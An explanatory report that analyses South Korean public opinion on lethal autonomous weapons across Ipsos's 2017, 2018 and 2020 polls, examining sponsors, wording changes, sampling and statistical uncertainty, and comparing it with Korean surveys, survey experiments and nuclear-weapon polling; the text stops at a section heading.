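# South Korean public opinion on autonomous weapons in international polls

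## What did the polls ask, and who ran them?

A lethal autonomous weapons system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The polling company Ipsos asked people in South Korea and more than twenty other countries how they felt about the use of such weapons in war, first in January 2017 and again in late 2018 and late 2020. Most South Koreans were opposed each time, with 62% against in the first wave, 74% in the second and 65% in the third. A coalition that wants a treaty against these weapons commissioned the second and third waves. The wording changed between the first and second waves, and the age range changed between the second and third, so differences in the results may partly reflect these changes rather than shifts in opinion.

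### The weapons, and why South Korea

A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, but a person at a screen still picks the target and gives the order to fire. An autonomous weapon does both without that person. Researchers at the University of British Columbia made the same distinction in an earlier international survey, described in Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* (2015), between systems in which the machine decides to use lethal force and those in which a human elsewhere decides.

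The pollsters' description is close to one that diplomats have provisionally agreed on. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028 without a mandate to negotiate rules. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the states' group of experts, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed to describe such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the characterization in the group's later draft report workable.

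South Korean opinion on autonomous weapons is informative because the country's army faces North Korea's across the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) and its arms industry has built weapons close to the kind the polls asked about. The military is also buying a lot of unmanned equipment. In November 2026 it opened a Defense Drone Agency, days after Kim Jong Un had attended a drone expo in the North, according to Park (2026), in *Seoul launches new drone development agency to counter North Korean advances*. Bahk (2026) reported in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* that the military plans to acquire more than 20,000 cheap expendable drones. This equipment is not necessarily autonomous in the polls' sense. At an army exercise in October 2026, AI assisted with targeting before mortars and suicide drones struck, but army leaders spoke of unmanned equipment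 under human command, according to Bahk (2026), in *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*.

The Korean weapon that comes up most often in this debate is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed by a team led by Samsung Techwin. It carries cameras, heat and motion detectors and a machine gun, and it can call out a warning and recognize raised hands as surrender. Sources disagree about whether it could fire by itself. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, thought that it probably could, with a human supervisor able to switch it off. Part of his evidence is that the leader of the Samsung team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot was able to make it. That one word is weak evidence, but a report for the US Office of Naval Research and the roboticist Ronald Arkin also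 credited the gun with an autonomous function. In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesperson said that the robots could not fire automatically. Velez-Green replies that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to such a function, which is a reason to give the denial less weight but doesn't show that it was false.

The better evidence suggests that a human decided whether the SGR-A1 fired. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a systematic survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says the SGR-A1 "reportedly" only alerted an operator, who then took control, issued a warning and decided whether to shoot. Human Rights Watch (2012), which had good reason to emphasise the danger, also described a robot that fires if a human grants the command, and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

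Accounts also conflict on where the gun stood. Army Technology reported a trial at a guard post on the southern side of the buffer zone, and Velez-Green mentions reports of a 2010 test in the DMZ. SIPRI says that no such gun was ever deployed inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. It also says that the SGR-A1 was out of service by November 2017, a year before the second poll.

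The Super aEgis II, a lesser-known Korean gun, fits the definition better. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step alone, from detection to firing. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes in which an operator must authorize each shot or can override the gun. DODAAM kept the fully autonomous mode but said every customer had set the gun to require a human command.

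### Who paid

Ipsos is a market research company that began in France in 1975 and now works in about 90 countries. It asked the questions in Global Advisor, its regular multi-country online survey.

In its release on the 2017 wave, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*, Ipsos names no client and presents the figures as Global Advisor data. Mines Action Canada, in *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems*, also welcomed the results as something Ipsos had released, from a survey that "included a question" on the subject. Mines Action Canada co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty against the weapons, and would presumably have mentioned it if the Campaign had paid. It is fairly safe to infer from this silence that the 2017 wave was Ipsos's own.

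There is no such doubt about the next two polls. Ipsos carried out the 2018 wave "on behalf of Human Rights Watch for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", as it states in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). In *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*, the Campaign says it commissioned the 2020 wave. Ipsos's wording does not clearly separate the two organisations, which is understandable because they were closely linked. Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses, co-founded and coordinated the Campaign, and Mary Wareham spoke for both. The coalition grew from 88 member organisations by the time of the second release (Human Rights Watch, 2019) to 172 by the time of the third (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

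Ipsos ran a fourth wave in 2024 for a different client, Lex International, and asked about developing the weapons as well as using them. Ipsos describes its method in *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

| Wave | Fieldwork in South Korea | Client | Korean sample | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | January 2017 | None named | About 500 | 16–64 |
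| 2018 | 26 November – 7 December 2018 | Campaign, through Human Rights Watch | 501 | 16–64 |
| 2020 | 20 November – 4 December 2020 | Campaign | 500 | 16–74 |
| 2024 | 20 September – 4 October 2024 | Lex International | 500 | 16–74 |

Ipsos drew the samples and weighted the data in the same way for every client, so a poll is not wrong just because an advocacy group paid for it. A client can still influence the choice of questions and the publicity, and there are signs of both here. In 2018 and 2020 Ipsos asked opponents of the weapons which of five concerns they had: illegality, lack of accountability, a moral line, cost or technical failure. The releases contain no matching question for supporters, so the polls gathered reasons for opposing the weapons but none for supporting them. Human Rights Watch also opened its 2019 announcement by saying that most people opposed the "development"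 of such weapons, although Ipsos had asked only about their use.

### The wording

Mines Action Canada reproduced the 2017 question at the time. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons systems. They then read that these systems "are capable of" selecting and attacking targets without human intervention, unlike present-day drones, "where humans select and attack targets". They were then asked how they felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. They could strongly or somewhat support it, strongly or somewhat oppose it, or say they were unsure. "Opposition" in the published figures combines the two opposing answers as a share of all respondents, including those who were unsure.

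The 2018 poll kept the same framing but changed two details. It called the weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", using "lethal" in both the opening sentence and the question, and said they "would be capable" of attacking alone. Human Rights Watch acknowledged a slight revision. The 2020 poll reused the 2018 text, as Human Rights Watch (2021) confirms in its longer analysis of the surveys. In *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Ipsos presents this text as the one respondents saw in all three surveys, but the 2017 text was different.

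Small wording changes like this can affect answers. "Lethal" is the usual diplomatic term, so it wasn't added to sway respondents, but it brings killing to mind for people who might otherwise have pictured one missile shooting down another. It most likely increases opposition.

The effect of changing "are" to "would be" is harder to predict. People who read that the weapons exist may conclude that an enemy has them too and that their own country cannot safely refuse them, in which case the conditional wording makes opposition easier. But a hypothetical weapon is also less alarming than a real one, and people may feel less need to have a view on it. It is unclear which effect is larger, or whether either would be detectable in a sample of 500.

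All three waves opened with a sentence about the United Nations' review, which changed only by the addition of "lethal". The mention of the UN therefore cannot explain any change between the waves, though it may well have raised opposition in all of them. Respondents who have never thought about the subject learn, before answering, that an international body finds it serious enough to review and that the issues are partly legal and moral. The sentence also includes the word "strategic", which might remind South Koreans of the North, but as a whole it reads like a description of a problem. The contrast with drones has a similar effect because it draws attention to the lack of human involvement. It is also useful, because without it many people would have answered about drones.

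The Ipsos question doesn't mention an enemy, a border or a soldier the weapon might replace, so respondents had to fill in these details themselves. One person in Seoul could have imagined a sentry gun facing the DMZ, and another a swarm of drones over a city. Ipsos also didn't ask about a ban, and someone who dislikes the use of these weapons might still want the army to own some in case the other side does.

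Korean opposition rose after 2017, but the published figures do not separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of the new client and almost two years of news. Ipsos could have measured the effect of the wording by showing half of the 2018 sample the old text and half the new, but its release describes no such split.

### The Korean samples

Each wave surveyed about 500 South Koreans online through the Ipsos panel. The 2017 number is the least certain because Ipsos's figures are inconsistent. Its release gives "approximately 500+" for South Korea and a total of 11,500 for all countries, but the sample sizes it lists for each country add up to about 18,000.

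Ipsos weighted the answers to the census. If young men make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, each young man's answer counts for more. Ipsos also sorts countries by internet use, and it regards the South Korean sample as representative of the population within the age range because enough people there are online. It makes no such claim for China, India or Turkey. Their samples lean towards richer and better-connected people, so comparing South Korea with any of the three means comparing unlike groups.

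Nobody in the 2017 and 2018 samples was over 64, so nobody in them was old enough to remember the Korean War. The 2020 wave raised the age limit to 74 and included a few people who had been small children during the war. Across all countries in these polls, older people were more opposed to autonomous weapons than younger people. If the same holds in South Korea, adding people aged 65 to 74 should have raised opposition slightly in 2020, so the wider age range is a poor explanation for the fall that Ipsos recorded.

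These samples are "representative" only in a limited sense. They are non-probability samples, made up of people who had joined a survey panel rather than people selected at random from the population. Weighting corrects for traits that the census records, but not for other ways in which people who join panels may differ from people of the same age and sex who don't. The usual margin of error assumes random selection, so Ipsos states that it does not apply.

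Ipsos instead publishes a Bayesian credibility interval, the range in which the true figure probably lies given the data and the model's assumptions. The interval is ±5 points for 500 respondents and ±3.5 for 1,000. The model assumes, among other things, that the weighted panel behaves much like a random sample, so the interval accounts for random sampling error but not for any bias in who joins the panel.

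Weighting has a price of its own. When some answers count for more than others, 500 people carry less information than 500 equal answers would. The design effect measures the loss. In the formula of the statistician Leslie Kish, which Ipsos uses, it is

n × Σw² ÷ (Σw)²

where n is the number of respondents and w the weight of each. With equal weights this comes to exactly 1. For the 2018 wave Ipsos reports 1.5, which leaves 500 respondents worth about 333. Precision changes with the square root of the sample size, so ±5 should widen to about ±6.1; Ipsos publishes a more cautious ±6.5. The 1.5 is a figure for the whole study, and the Korean weights may have been more even than that, or less.

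The difference between two waves carries the uncertainty of both. If each wave has an interval of ±6.5 points, the difference has one of about ±9 (6.5 × √2). The Korean rise of twelve points between 2017 and 2018 is larger than that, but the fall of nine points by 2020 is right at the edge and could be little more than chance.

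## How did South Koreans answer, and how did they compare with other countries?

A majority of South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons in each poll. Opposition was lowest in 2017, at 62%, which is still above half even with Ipsos's more cautious interval of ±6.5 points. Korean opposition was also higher than the all-country figure each time, but by a wide margin only in 2018.

| Wave | Opposed | In support | Unsure | Opposed, all countries | Korea's rank by opposition |
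|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 56% | Joint 8th of 23 |
| 2018 | 74% | 15% | About 11% | 61% | Joint 2nd of 26 |
| 2020 | 65% | Not published | Not published | 61% or 62% | Joint 11th of 28 |

The unsure share for 2018 is 100 minus the other two shares, so rounding may have moved it by a point. For 2020, Ipsos reported an all-country average of 61%, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported 62%. The simple average of the Campaign's 28 published national figures is 61.4%, so 61% is probably the better number.

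Neither release says what share of South Koreans supported the weapons or were unsure in 2020, but the two shares must add up to about 35%. Ipsos lists France (30%), Japan (29%) and the Netherlands (26%) as the countries with the most unsure respondents, so the South Korean unsure share was presumably no higher than 26%. That would put support somewhere between about 9% and 35%, which is too wide a range to show whether support rose as opposition fell or only uncertainty did.

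Ipsos's detailed table for 2017, unlike its later releases, separates strong from mild opposition. In South Korea, 33% were strongly opposed and 29% somewhat opposed, compared with 36% and 20% across all countries. Koreans were more likely than average to oppose the weapons but slightly less likely to oppose them strongly. Nearly half of the Korean opponents were only somewhat opposed, and people with mild views may be quicker to change them.

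Between 2017 and 2018, Korean opposition rose by twelve points, while support fell by six points and the unsure share fell by about the same amount. About half of the rise in opposition therefore reflects a smaller unsure group, and the other half reflects lower support. Among Koreans who had an opinion, opposition rose from 75% to 83%.

### Comparison with other countries

South Korean opposition to autonomous weapons exceeded the all-country figure by 6 points in 2017, 13 in 2018 and about 4 in 2020. The 2017 and 2020 gaps are within Ipsos's margin of ±6.5 points, so only the 2018 poll clearly shows more opposition in South Korea than across all countries.

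Small differences in opposition can produce large differences in rank. South Korea fell from joint second in 2018 to joint eleventh in 2020, but one more percentage point of opposition in 2020 would have made it joint sixth. In 19 of the 28 countries that year, including South Korea, opposition was between 59% and 70%.

South Korea's second place in 2018 depended partly on weighting. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (Ipsos, 2019) reports 360 opponents among 501 Korean respondents, or 72%. Weighting to the census presumably raised this to 74%. On the raw counts, South Korea would have come sixth, behind Sweden, Turkey, Germany, Hungary and Colombia. The weighted figure is still the right one to quote, because the raw sample may have had too many or too few people of a given age or sex.

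American opposition was 45%, 52% and 55% in the three waves. Korean opposition was at least ten points higher each time, a gap larger than the two samples' combined uncertainty. In China, opposition was 36%, then 60%, then 53%. In 2017, more Chinese respondents supported the weapons (47%, according to Ipsos) than opposed them, whereas Korean opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The better-off Chinese sample may explain some of this gap.

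Japan is the most interesting comparison, because it is also a democracy and a US ally within range of North Korean missiles. Japanese opposition was 51%, 48% and 59%, and in 2018 it was 26 points lower than in South Korea. Support that year was almost identical, at 14% in Japan and 15% in South Korea, but about 38% of Japanese respondents were unsure, compared with 11% of South Koreans. Among people with an opinion, 77% of Japanese and 83% of South Koreans were opposed.

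The 2018 poll shows that South Koreans were much more willing than the Japanese to take a side, but it is poor evidence that they were much more hostile to these weapons. Koreans may have thought about the subject more, or Japanese respondents may be more comfortable choosing "unsure" in surveys generally. The gap in opposition shrank to six points in 2020, when the share of Japanese respondents who were unsure fell to 29%.

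Low support for these weapons is common in other countries too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States but not South Korea. The survey asked about six military uses of AI, from non-lethal decision support to lethal force without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Ipsos asked Koreans only about this type of weapon, so their answers aren't evidence of opposition to military AI in general.

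### Why Korean opponents objected

Opponents in 2018 could choose more than one of the concerns that Ipsos listed.

- **Moral line:** 63% of Korean opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, compared with 66% of opponents in all countries.
- **Technical failure:** 47% worried about it, compared with 45%.
- **Accountability:** 44% said the weapons would be unaccountable, compared with 54%.
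- **Illegality:** 12% said the weapons would be illegal, compared with 21%.

Cost worried 7% of Korean opponents and 10% overall.

Ipsos split its table of reasons into two halves and printed the total for accountability as 54% in one and 48% in the other. The country figures support 54%, since they average 53% when weighted by each country's number of opponents and 55% when weighted equally. The text of the release also uses 54%.

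Each Korean share is uncertain by up to about six points, given the 360 Korean opponents and the study's design effect of 1.5. The Korean shares for the moral line and technical failure are therefore indistinguishable from the totals. The shares for accountability and illegality are lower than the totals by more than chance would easily explain, and the 12% for illegality was the lowest in any of the 26 countries.

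Part of the shortfall may be because Korean opponents chose fewer reasons each, about 1.75 compared with about two for opponents overall. Leaving out "I don't know", the Korean percentages add up to 175, compared with 205 for all countries. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Koreans chose technical failure as often as anyone else. Koreans may see legal arguments as less relevant to a weapon that no treaty specifically bans, or the Korean translation may have made "illegal" sound narrower, but there is no way to tell from the poll.

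The mix of reasons also affects how firm the opposition might be. Opponents who worry only about malfunctions could accept a weapon that had proved reliable, but those who think machines should never kill presumably could not. Jungherr and colleagues draw a similar distinction between principled opposition and opposition that depends on outcomes. Respondents could tick several boxes and the release gives only the total for each, so it is unknown how many Koreans objected only on technical grounds. The releases for 2020 give reasons only for all countries combined.

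### How much did opinion change?

A standard way to compare two waves is to ask how large a difference would arise by chance if opinion had stayed the same. The usual threshold, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty, is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares opposed in the two waves and n₁ and n₂ the effective sample sizes, about 333 each after the design effect. For 2017 and 2018 the calculation is

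1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 333 + 0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 333) ≈ 0.07

or seven points. The threshold between 2018 and 2020 is also about seven. By this test both the rise of twelve points and the fall of nine stand out.

The fall from 74% to 65% is less secure on Ipsos's own wider interval, which puts the threshold at about nine points. Because the published figures are rounded, the true fall in the sample could be anywhere from eight to ten points. The net rise of three points from 2017 to 2020 is well below either threshold, so those two waves alone give no reason to think that Korean opinion changed.

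Both thresholds allow only for sampling error, and the other countries' results suggest that this is not enough. Between 2018 and 2020 the average across all countries hardly changed, but individual countries moved up or down by about five points on average. Sampling error alone should have produced an average movement of less than three points. Six of the 26 countries moved by nine points or more: opposition rose by 16 in Brazil, 12 in Israel and 11 in Japan, and fell by 12 in France and by 9 in both the Netherlands and South Korea.

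Opinion may really have shifted that much in so many places, in opposite directions and in only two years. It seems at least as likely that online panels vary between waves in ways the formula leaves out, for instance because the company recruits different kinds of people. If so, a Korean change of nine points is fairly ordinary, and even the rise of twelve is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

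### What might explain the rise and fall?

The change of wording in 2018 might account for a few points of the Korean rise. If the new text, which Ipsos kept in 2020, made people more likely to object, opposition should have risen once and then stayed level. The all-country average followed this pattern, rising from 56% to 61% and staying there. The wording can't explain the later fall in Korea, and its effect can't have been the same everywhere, because opposition dropped by ten points in Russia and six in Brazil when the wording changed, according to Human Rights Watch.

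The wider age range in 2020 could explain at most part of the fall in opposition. People aged 65 to 74 make up roughly a tenth of South Koreans in that range. Even if none of them had opposed the weapons, and opinion among everyone else had stayed the same, opposition would have fallen only from 74% to about 67%.

Changes in relations with North Korea fit the timing better. The leaders of the two Koreas met three times in 2018, and fieldwork for the second wave began two months after the third meeting. Relations had worsened by the third wave, and the North blew up the two countries' joint liaison office in June 2020. If people want autonomous weapons more when they feel threatened, these changes would explain both the rise and the fall.

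Some indirect evidence supports that mechanism. Jungherr and colleagues found that people with more hawkish views were more supportive of military AI, as were people in Europe who distrusted Russia more. But their survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a public changes its mind as a threat grows or recedes. A general belief that AI is beneficial also predicted support more strongly than hawkishness did.

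The main problem with the North Korean explanation is that opposition also rose and then fell in countries that had no such thaw. In France it went from 46% to 59% and back to 47%. It rose by 13 points in Hungary and then fell by 4, and in Turkey it rose by 21 points and then fell by 5. South Korea's rise was only the sixth largest among the 23 countries polled in both of the first two waves. A purely Korean cause could have added to the rise, but it isn't needed to explain the numbers.

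In 2018, foreign researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean science university, over its military AI work. The dispute could have made Koreans more aware of the issue, and its effect could have faded by 2020, but the same objection applies to this explanation. Ipsos's 2018 release lists only two questions, one on support and one on reasons for opposition. Neither covered whether people had heard of KAIST or how they felt about the North, so the data don't show whether either event affected anyone's answer.

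Chance may also have raised the 2018 figure. An unusually high reading is more likely than an average one to contain an upward error, so the next reading will tend to be lower even if opinion stays the same. The international results seem to fit this pattern, known as regression to the mean. Six of the seven countries most opposed in 2018 were less opposed in 2020, while five of the six least opposed became more opposed.

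A small lasting increase from the wording, plus a 2018 sample that came out high by chance, would produce roughly the Korean results of 62%, 74% and 65%. This is the simplest explanation and probably the best default, but three results are far too few to establish it or rule out the others.

### The missing results from 2024

A fourth South Korean result could have helped show whether 74% or 65% was closer to the normal level, but the Korean figures from Ipsos's 2024 wave do not appear to be public. Ipsos's announcement of that wave gives only the method and a link to the questionnaire.

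The latest available Korean figure is six years old and predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where autonomous drones have become an important part of the fighting. More recent international polling does not show whether Korean opinion on these weapons has changed. Ipsos (2026) found that 66% of people across 30 countries believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, and that concern about it escaping human control had risen sharply. But someone could share that fear and still want their own army to have autonomous weapons, particularly if they expected an enemy to use them first.

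## What do surveys made in South Korea and survey experiments add?

Ipsos asked South Koreans only about the use of autonomous weapons. A later Korean master's thesis, *Risk Perception and Acceptance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Yang, 2026), also covered their development. It found that soldiers were more willing than the public to accept developing these weapons, but less willing to accept using them. Experiments in other countries show that answers also depend heavily on how accurate people believe the weapons to be. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on Koreans.

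### Developing the weapons and using them

Yang Ho-Suk surveyed 1,222 members of the public and 155 active-duty military personnel for a degree at UNIST, a science and technology university in Ulsan. The survey separated the development and adoption of autonomous weapons from their deployment and use, and divided use by type of mission.

Yang treats acceptance of autonomous weapons as a moral judgment about the conduct of war rather than a liking for technology. The thesis draws on two principles of just war theory. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Yang used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with acceptance while holding the others constant. In both groups, perceptions about these principles and about risk predicted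 acceptance best, especially acceptance of use. Demographic characteristics and general attitudes to AI predicted it less well.

This result is partly to be expected, because thinking that a weapon will hit civilians is close to thinking that the army shouldn't use it. Jungherr and colleagues found instead that belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor, even for fully autonomous lethal force, but they didn't measure whether people expected the weapon to spare civilians. The two findings may be compatible, because people who think well of AI may also expect it to recognize civilians. General attitudes toward AI would then explain little more in a regression that already includes this expectation.

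Respondents with more objective knowledge of AI were less accepting of the weapons' use. They may have a better idea of how such systems fail, although knowledge could also go with some other trait that the survey didn't measure. The result is evidence against the idea that Koreans object mainly because they don't understand the technology. An earlier Korean study, Han and Lee's (2019) *구조방정식 모델을 활용한 무인화 기술 친숙성이 지상전력 발전 기대감에 미치는 영향*, found that people more familiar with unmanned systems had higher hopes for what those systems would do for ground forces. The two findings need not conflict, because many unmanned systems have a human operator, and people can expect a machine to be useful without wanting it to decide whom to kill.

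The difference between soldiers and the public is the most interesting result and the hardest to explain. Soldiers may see the weapons as a deterrent or worry about falling behind North Korea, while also knowing how often equipment fails and that they would be near it when it does. Yang suggests that the lower acceptance of use may reflect organizational and contextual factors that the survey didn't fully capture, and recommends qualitative research.

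Even if Yang had drawn the 155 soldiers at random, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about eight points, and a gap between soldiers and the public would have to be about that large to be distinguishable from chance. In the thesis's abstract, Yang describes the public sample as nationally stratified but does not say this of the soldiers. If they came mostly from a few units or ranks, they could differ from the rest of the military in ways that the margin of error does not cover. There are also too few of them to compare groups such as conscripts and career officers reliably.

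UNIST restricts the full thesis to its own members, and the public abstract gives no percentages. The abstract shows that soldiers accepted the use of autonomous weapons less than the public did, but not whether most people in either group accepted it. It therefore can't be used to check Ipsos's finding that majorities opposed their use.

### Other Korean surveys

Very few other Korean surveys have asked about these weapons. Yang's appears to be the only one with public findings on whether people accept them.

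The Korea Institute of Public Administration, a government think tank, surveyed experts about AI risk in June 2017, with Gallup Korea carrying out the survey. In the questionnaire, *인공지능 확산에 따른 전문가 위험 인식조사* (2017), the institute asked how likely AI was to kill people, cause mass killing or lead to the deliberate outbreak of war. It also asked how important it was to set up a global body for joint research, ethics, norms and standards on AI risk, and gave a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons as an example. That item can't measure support for a treaty, because an expert could call the body very important for its safety standards and have no interest in the ban. Experts' views are also a poor guide to public opinion.

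The polling company Hankook Research regularly surveys about 1,000 adults on their views of AI. Its November 2023 survey, published in *인공지능에 대한 인식과 전망* (2024), asked how far they would trust AI in six fields, none of them military, and whether AI could pose a physical threat if it became aggressive. The second question is about AI going wrong rather than a weapon that an army has chosen to use. The June 2025 survey, *인공지능에 대한 관심 및 발전 체감도, 미래 변화 인식에 대한 조사* (2025), found that 60% felt fear about recent advances in AI and 79% felt hopeful anticipation, but its questions on feelings and expected changes didn't mention weapons.

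The 2023 answers are still useful as background because they make it less likely that South Koreans oppose autonomous weapons out of a general distrust of machines. In that survey, 65% said they would trust AI to diagnose patients and perform surgery, where a mistake can also kill, and 58% would trust a court judgment written by AI. Trust in AI surgery was higher among people aged 60 and over (73%) than among those under 30 (55%). Across the Ipsos countries, older people were more opposed to autonomous weapons. If this is also true in South Korea, the age group with more trust in AI surgery is also more opposed to letting AI choose targets.

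### Support for nuclear weapons

South Koreans are not generally averse to powerful weapons. In an August 2026 Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 adults, 65% wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons and 30% did not, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*. The margin of error was ±3.1 points.

Support for South Korean nuclear weapons was also high when Ipsos ran its polls. The Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul, found support of roughly 54% to 69% between 2010 and 2020, according to the NK News article *South Koreans have learned to stop worrying and love the bomb*. By March 2025 support had reached 76.2%, the highest in the institute's series of polls (Asan Institute, 2025).

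The polls imply that some South Koreans opposed autonomous weapons and also wanted nuclear weapons. The lowest Ipsos figure for opposition to autonomous weapons is 62%, and the lowest Asan figure for nuclear support is about 54%. These add up to 116%, so if both polls were accurate, at least 16% of South Koreans held both views. Using the 74% opposition from 2018 raises the minimum to 28%. The true overlap could be much larger. These minimums are approximate because the two sets of polls used different samples and age ranges.

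Gallup asked about possessing nuclear weapons and Ipsos about using autonomous ones, so the two results don't show that Koreans find autonomous weapons worse than nuclear ones. Someone can want their country to have nuclear weapons without wanting it to use them. Of the 55% who didn't think North Korea posed a risk of war, 58% still wanted nuclear weapons, and Gallup took this to suggest that many people see them as a deterrent.

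Fear of North Korea does seem to matter, though. Gallup's published shares imply that support for nuclear weapons was between about 70% and 85% among the 39% who thought North Korea could start a war, well above the 58% among those who did not. This is Korean evidence that people who feel threatened are more favorable to a powerful weapon, as the North Korean explanation for the changes in the Ipsos results assumes. But it compares different people at one time, and it concerns nuclear rather than autonomous weapons.

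Koreans' views on nuclear weapons also appear to depend on the costs mentioned in the question. Seoul National University's Institute for Peace and Unification Studies asked 1,785 people to imagine that sanctions had cut personal incomes by a quarter. According to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*, 37% still supported a South Korean bomb if the sanctions were permanent. That is far below the 65% and 76% in the Gallup and Asan polls, and differences between the surveys probably don't explain all of the gap.

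### What a general question misses

The Ipsos question left respondents to imagine the circumstances, and people may judge an autonomous drone differently depending on whether the alternative is a soldier, a human-piloted drone or no attack. Experiments can measure the effect of such details by giving randomly assigned groups different versions of the same story.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022. Participants read that a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could attack with a drone whose human pilot chose the target or with one whose computer program did. All participants read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, and then said which one they preferred the commander to use.

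The control group read nothing more. The other three groups read that, in data from past operations, the risk of misidentification was either equal for both drones, modestly higher for the piloted drone, or much higher for the piloted drone. The published figures include the control group's share and the odds ratios between successive groups, so the other groups' shares can be estimated.

| Information about risk | Preferred the autonomous drone |
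|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | About 66% |

When the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate than the piloted one, the share of participants who preferred it rose from a small minority to a majority. The share rose further when the advantage was large, but this increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. About a third of participants still preferred the piloted drone, so accuracy wasn't the only thing that mattered.

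The low starting point partly reflects what people assumed about the technology. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who read the control version estimated the risk of misidentification, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer a human pilot.

The 7% comes from a question that made participants choose between two drones, so someone who found both acceptable but slightly preferred the piloted one would count against the autonomous one. The figure therefore doesn't measure support for autonomous weapons, and it isn't comparable to the 15% of South Koreans who told Ipsos in 2018 that they supported them.

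A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful killings. This made no significant difference. Perhaps participants already assumed that someone would be held accountable for a mistake, or perhaps one sentence about officers didn't reassure them. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought that legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than others to choose it. Respondents can evidently agree with a criticism without basing their preference on it, so the 44% of Korean opponents who ticked accountability on Ipsos's list in 2018 may not all have opposed the weapons for that reason.

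*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarizes a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

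Wording may also explain why the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues seems to show less opposition than the Ipsos polls. Respondents rated, on a seven-point scale, how appropriate it was for an AI-controlled "defense system" to destroy "enemy units on the battlefield" without human intervention. The average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. This question describes protection against an armed enemy, whereas the Ipsos question named no enemy and began by mentioning the UN's review. The surveys also took place years apart, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

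### What may carry over to Koreans

Koreans would probably also accept most military uses of AI more readily than fully autonomous killing. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed nine very different countries, and fully autonomous killing had the least support in all of them. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support for military AI. However, a shared sense of threat is evidently not enough to predict one public's level of support from another's. Support was relatively high in Taiwan, which, like South Korea, has a hostile neighbor, but in the Ipsos polls, South Koreans were somewhat more opposed to autonomous weapons than people in other countries.

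Better accuracy would probably raise support for autonomous weapons in South Korea too. The effect was similar in four countries across Asia and three other continents. It is also consistent with Yang's finding that acceptance was associated with perceptions of distinction and risk. The size of the effect among Koreans is unknown.

If Koreans responded as Americans did, the moral objection that 63% of Korean opponents gave Ipsos in 2018 might be less firm than it appears. Americans who were more concerned about human dignity were less inclined to choose the autonomous drone. But in *Algorithmic Aversion?* many participants seemed willing to set that concern aside when the piloted drone was more likely to hit civilians.

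The American scenario is a poor match for the use that many Koreans may have in mind. Few civilians would come near a sentry gun facing the DMZ, but a mistaken shot there could start a fight with North Korea. Neither experiment tested how people weigh that danger. The finding that the type of enemy made no difference doesn't show how they would weigh it either, because an unnamed aggressive state in a story is much less frightening than a real one within artillery range of Seoul.

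## Did the results enter policy debate?

Campaigners used the polls to argue that governments were ignoring their citizens, but there is little sign that anyone in South Korea used them. The government's main statements on autonomous weapons don't mention public opinion, and since 2015 the government has insisted less on human control. A Korean institution did respond to a boycott by foreign scientists in 2018, but the boycott had nothing to do with polling.

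### How campaigners used the figures

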